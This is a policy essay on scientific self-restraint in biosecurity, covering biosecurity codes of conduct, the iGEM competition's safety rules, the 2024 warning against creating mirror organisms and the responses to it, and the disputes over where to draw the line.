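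Scientists, ethicists and others returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. Writing for a French site critical of genetic engineering, Bossu (2025) points out in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* that the participants failed to produce a joint statement. But according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, people at the meeting did sign an entreaty about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. The 1975 conference dealt with only one new technique, and a fairly small group of academic biologists could speak for most of the people using it. Nobody could speak for all of biotechnology in 2025, so agreement on a single danger may have been the most anyone could expect.

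### Codes of conduct

Codes of conduct are far more common than pauses and less demanding. In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies, issued a statement on biosecurity that nearly 70 academies endorsed. Under the statement, scientists should consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work, refuse research that can only do harm, keep dangerous materials safe, teach others about the problem, and report suspected violations of the treaty banning biological weapons. The panel meant the statement as a basis for more detailed national codes.

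The Dutch academy of sciences published one of the first biosecurity codes of conduct in 2007. It asks researchers to look for dual-use aspects when they apply for funding and again while they work, and to limit the risk of misuse when they publish. It also asks institutions to control access to sensitive material and protect anyone who reports a concern.

The Dutch code did poorly in an early test, Ron Fouchier's H5N1 research. The code was four years old when he announced his results, yet it had not brought the work to ministers' attention. This is only one case, and the code may have changed projects that never reached the newspapers.

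The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 came from Tianjin University in China, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, the panel's successor. Their ten principles cover matters such as training, publication and the role of institutions, and governments and universities can use them to write or revise their own codes. Having Chinese and American institutions agree on a text is useful, but a scientist could work for years in a country whose academy supports the guidelines without hearing of them.

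In 2022, WHO published a longer, non-binding guidance framework, mainly for governments and institutions. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes it as a set of values, principles and practical tools for anticipating risks early, reviewing research, overseeing funding and publishing responsibly. Governments can adapt the framework to their own laws, which makes it easier to adopt but harder to tell whether a particular country has followed it.

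No published study seems to have compared scientists' conduct before and after any of the four documents. The closest evidence is a 2009 survey of American life scientists, which found low awareness of codes. A code can hardly influence people who have never heard of it, though it might still work indirectly if a university bases its review forms on it.

Revill and colleagues concluded from the Zagreb workshop that codes and training needed proper assessment, perhaps using methods from other fields. One way would be to introduce a code at some universities a year before others, and count how many researchers at each ask a biosafety adviser about possible misuse. If more researchers asked at the universities that already had the code, that would show they had noticed it, though it would not prove that their work had become safer.

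### Teaching and the iGEM competition

Education might be the best way to make people aware of a norm before they have a project to defend. Revill and colleagues list efforts including training programmes in Denmark and Pakistan, a teaching module from Malaysia's science academy, and a Moroccan "biosecurity caravan". These examples show that teaching is possible in very different countries, but not what students remember five years later, when a surprising result appears just before a grant deadline.

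The iGEM competition goes further than most university courses because students must apply the lessons to their own projects. Teams describe their organisms and genetic parts on safety forms and need permission to use anything outside a list of lower-risk material. Organisers can disqualify a team that breaks the rules. Judges also assess how teams have considered their work's effects on society. By 2018 more than 300 teams were entering each year, so the programme reached thousands of young biologists from dozens of countries.

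The competition has an advantage over most codes because students want to take part. They cannot win a medal without following the safety rules, so compliance does not depend on conscience alone. The team that noticed its recycling project could destroy working equipment shows that some students do more than the forms require.

Experienced reviewers disagreed widely about the risks of past iGEM projects, which casts doubt on whether a shared culture produces shared judgements. The number of teams shows how many people the programme reaches, but not how they behave afterwards. To learn that, researchers would have to follow former competitors and compare them with similar students who never entered. Even then, students who choose a competition with safety rules may have been more careful from the start.

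### Mirror life

Biologists are now trying to establish a norm against creating mirror organisms, which nobody can yet do. Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines. A mirror organism would be built entirely from such molecules, and scientists worry that it could escape the immune systems and natural enemies that keep ordinary microbes in check.

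According to Ornes, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met at a workshop in February 2019 to discuss high-risk ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and chose mirror bacteria as one of them. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the biologist John Glass recalled. He also remembered that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had been in the room. Public funders in China and Germany supported mirror biology too.

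The concern spread privately at first. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the danger to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman in February 2022. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, hoping they would find a mistake. Through late 2023 and early 2024 a larger group invited experts to disprove the idea that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Some of these experts had worked towards making such cells, including Glass and Kate Adamala, who had shared the original American grant.

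In December 2024, 38 researchers published a warning in *Science* against pursuing mirror organisms (Stanford University, 2024), along with a 299-page technical report. They concluded that nobody should create them unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

Other bodies took up the warning quickly:

- In 2025 Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).
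- In June 2025 nearly a hundred experts, officials and funders met in Paris. The Institut Pasteur, which hosted them, reports that they agreed nobody should create mirror life and that funders should refuse to pay for it. A meeting in Manchester followed in September.
- The US National Academies held a workshop the same month and published its proceedings as National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).
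- In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for a global forum to set "red lines", as a summary of the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* explains. UNESCO has recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other charities also said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. Then the July 2026 US policy included the creation of mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding, through a footnote that counts such work as making a biological agent more harmful.

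That was 19 months after the warning, whereas 11 years passed between the mousepox paper and the first American DURC policy. The mirror-life scientists were partly lucky, since officials were already rewriting the rules for other reasons and could add a line. Their request was also easy to put into a rule. But the ban, like the rest of the policy, leaves a gap for privately funded work.

### Disagreement over where to stop

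Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, has published the most developed objection. Zhu (2025) accepts that nobody should create anything that could endanger health or the environment. But he thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that it is premature to restrict basic research because of them. He argues that the same reasoning would require governments to regulate distant dangers in physics, chemistry and computing too.

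Zhu would have governments wait to write rules on mirror cells until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from its separate parts. Nobody has done this yet, and he expects a mirror version to be much harder, so he reasons that governments would still have time to write rules and would know more by then. In the meantime, he and more than a dozen other researchers are drawing up voluntary limits on harmful molecules and organisms, whether ordinary or mirror.

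This is a sensible plan if the gap between the two achievements is long. If it is short, rules would come too late, and laboratories and companies would already have money invested in continuing. Szilard complained in 1935 that it would seem "premature to take some action until it will be too late". He was right about fission, but people who raise false alarms can make the same complaint.

The practical dispute is about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala and others would draw the line there, because they think getting from there to an organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu's laboratory has been working towards a simplified version since 2016, and he thinks it could greatly speed up the search for new drugs. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works with mirror proteins, said in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is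 a very, very bad idea* that the line should not lie "just before the final bad outcome". If it did, a small violation could lead to disaster. Oehm's company would presumably keep most of its business if the line were drawn further back, whereas Zhu's laboratory would lose a long-running project.

Scientists lose little by giving up mirror organisms. The WHO sees few benefits in them beyond satisfying curiosity, because chemists may be able to make enough of the useful molecules without them. Giving up the mirror ribosome, however, could mean giving up medicines. The agreement that appears broad in conference statements therefore covers work that hardly anyone wanted to do, and it weakens where someone has something to lose.

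Some scientists doubt the danger of mirror organisms. The chemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that drug-resistant microbes are likely to be a greater threat than mirror ones. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, put mirror organisms at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants the discussion to continue. Neither view gives much reason to build a mirror organism, since settling the question would require the experiment that people are worried about. The Institut Pasteur notes that researchers could learn a good deal by studying ordinary bacteria in mirror-image surroundings.

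Even supporters of the norm do not want to rely on it alone. Some who co-wrote the 2024 warning argued in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint would not be enough without lasting policy. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that funders require a risk assessment in every grant application and use their existing agreements to refuse money for high-risk mirror biology.

### Did the warning make the danger worse?

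A public warning about mirror life also draws attention to it. People who had never heard of the idea could learn from the headlines that respected scientists think it might end life on Earth. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. It could matter more here than with a disputed flu paper, because the scientists who said nobody should make such organisms also published a long analysis of whether they were feasible.

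The authors argue that silence was also dangerous. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, they believed that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. The events of 2019 support this view, since capable scientists in several countries were moving in that direction with public money. Warning each of them privately could not have reached the students and companies who would enter the field later.

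The idea was also already public. Chemists had pointed out the danger in *Science* in 1992, and *Wired* had written about it in 2010. Noema also quotes the geneticist George Church as saying that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. If he is right, the warning revealed less than it seemed to, though it may have shown such a person where to look.

The long wait before mirror life becomes possible is a reason to warn about it early, although Ellington, in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, doubted the value of raising an alarm so far ahead of any threat. Most estimates put mirror life at least ten years away, so an attacker who read about it in 2024 could do nothing with the idea for a long time, whereas funders could change their plans immediately. The same warning would be riskier and less useful once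 the technology existed.

It probably also helped that the scientists waited to publish. They first tested the argument with specialists for more than two years, then briefed the White House, research funders and several governments.

It is harder to say whether they needed to publish so much technical analysis. A short statement would have drawn attention to the danger while giving less help to anyone who wanted to exploit it. But other scientists would have had to take it on trust, and Zhu, Perrin and the German committee could not have checked the reasoning. Managed access to the most sensitive parts might have been a reasonable compromise.

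### Where norms have held

| | Capable groups | What people had to avoid | Cost of holding back | Outside support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, spring 1939 | Very few | Publishing certain results | High: credit and funding | Some journals | Failed within weeks |
| Fission, from June 1940 | Few in the United States | Publishing what a committee withheld | Lower: credit came later | Journal editors | Held |
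| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Fairly few | Named types of experiment | Low: a temporary pause | NIH, which later made rules | Held |
| H5N1, 2012 | Few | One type of experiment | Low at first: 60 days | Governments reviewing the work | Held for a year |
| General codes of conduct | Most life scientists | Often unclear | Varies | Usually weak | Mostly unmeasured |
| Mirror organisms | None yet | Creating one; earlier steps in dispute | Low, except for earlier steps | Charities and the US government | Not yet tested |

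Where norms held, only a few groups could do the work, and they knew fairly precisely what to avoid. They lost little by holding back, or at least didn't lose credit for a discovery. Funders or journals could also make it harder to break the norms.

The first fission agreement shows that having few groups is not enough to make a norm hold. According to Weart, only the Paris and Columbia teams were doing the crucial experiments in early 1939, and the agreement still collapsed. Joliot did not trust the others to keep to it and thought he could lose a lot if they broke it. Breit's system removed the need for that trust by letting editors and a committee decide what to publish. The most successful case of scientific self-censorship was therefore also a form of outside review, although the reviewers were physicists.

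These cases are too few to establish a rule, and historians are more likely to study an agreement that worked or failed dramatically than one that people forgot. The cases are better evidence of how norms affect well-meaning scientists who are tempted to go ahead because a rival might. None of them shows that a norm can stop a determined attacker or a secret government programme.

Ordinary dual-use research meets few of the conditions. Thousands of laboratories work with microbes, experts disagree about which projects are dangerous, and a scientist who gives up a good result may lose the best paper of their career. A general appeal to responsibility is unlikely to change much unless a funder, journal or employer builds it into a decision process that scientists already have to go through. An agreement not to do one specific thing is more likely to hold. Gérard Escher, an adviser to a Geneva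 science foundation, made a similar case for narrow red lines at the discussion described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

The first serious test of norms on mirror life will probably come well before anyone can make a mirror organism, when a laboratory is able to build a working mirror ribosome and a drug company offers to pay for it.
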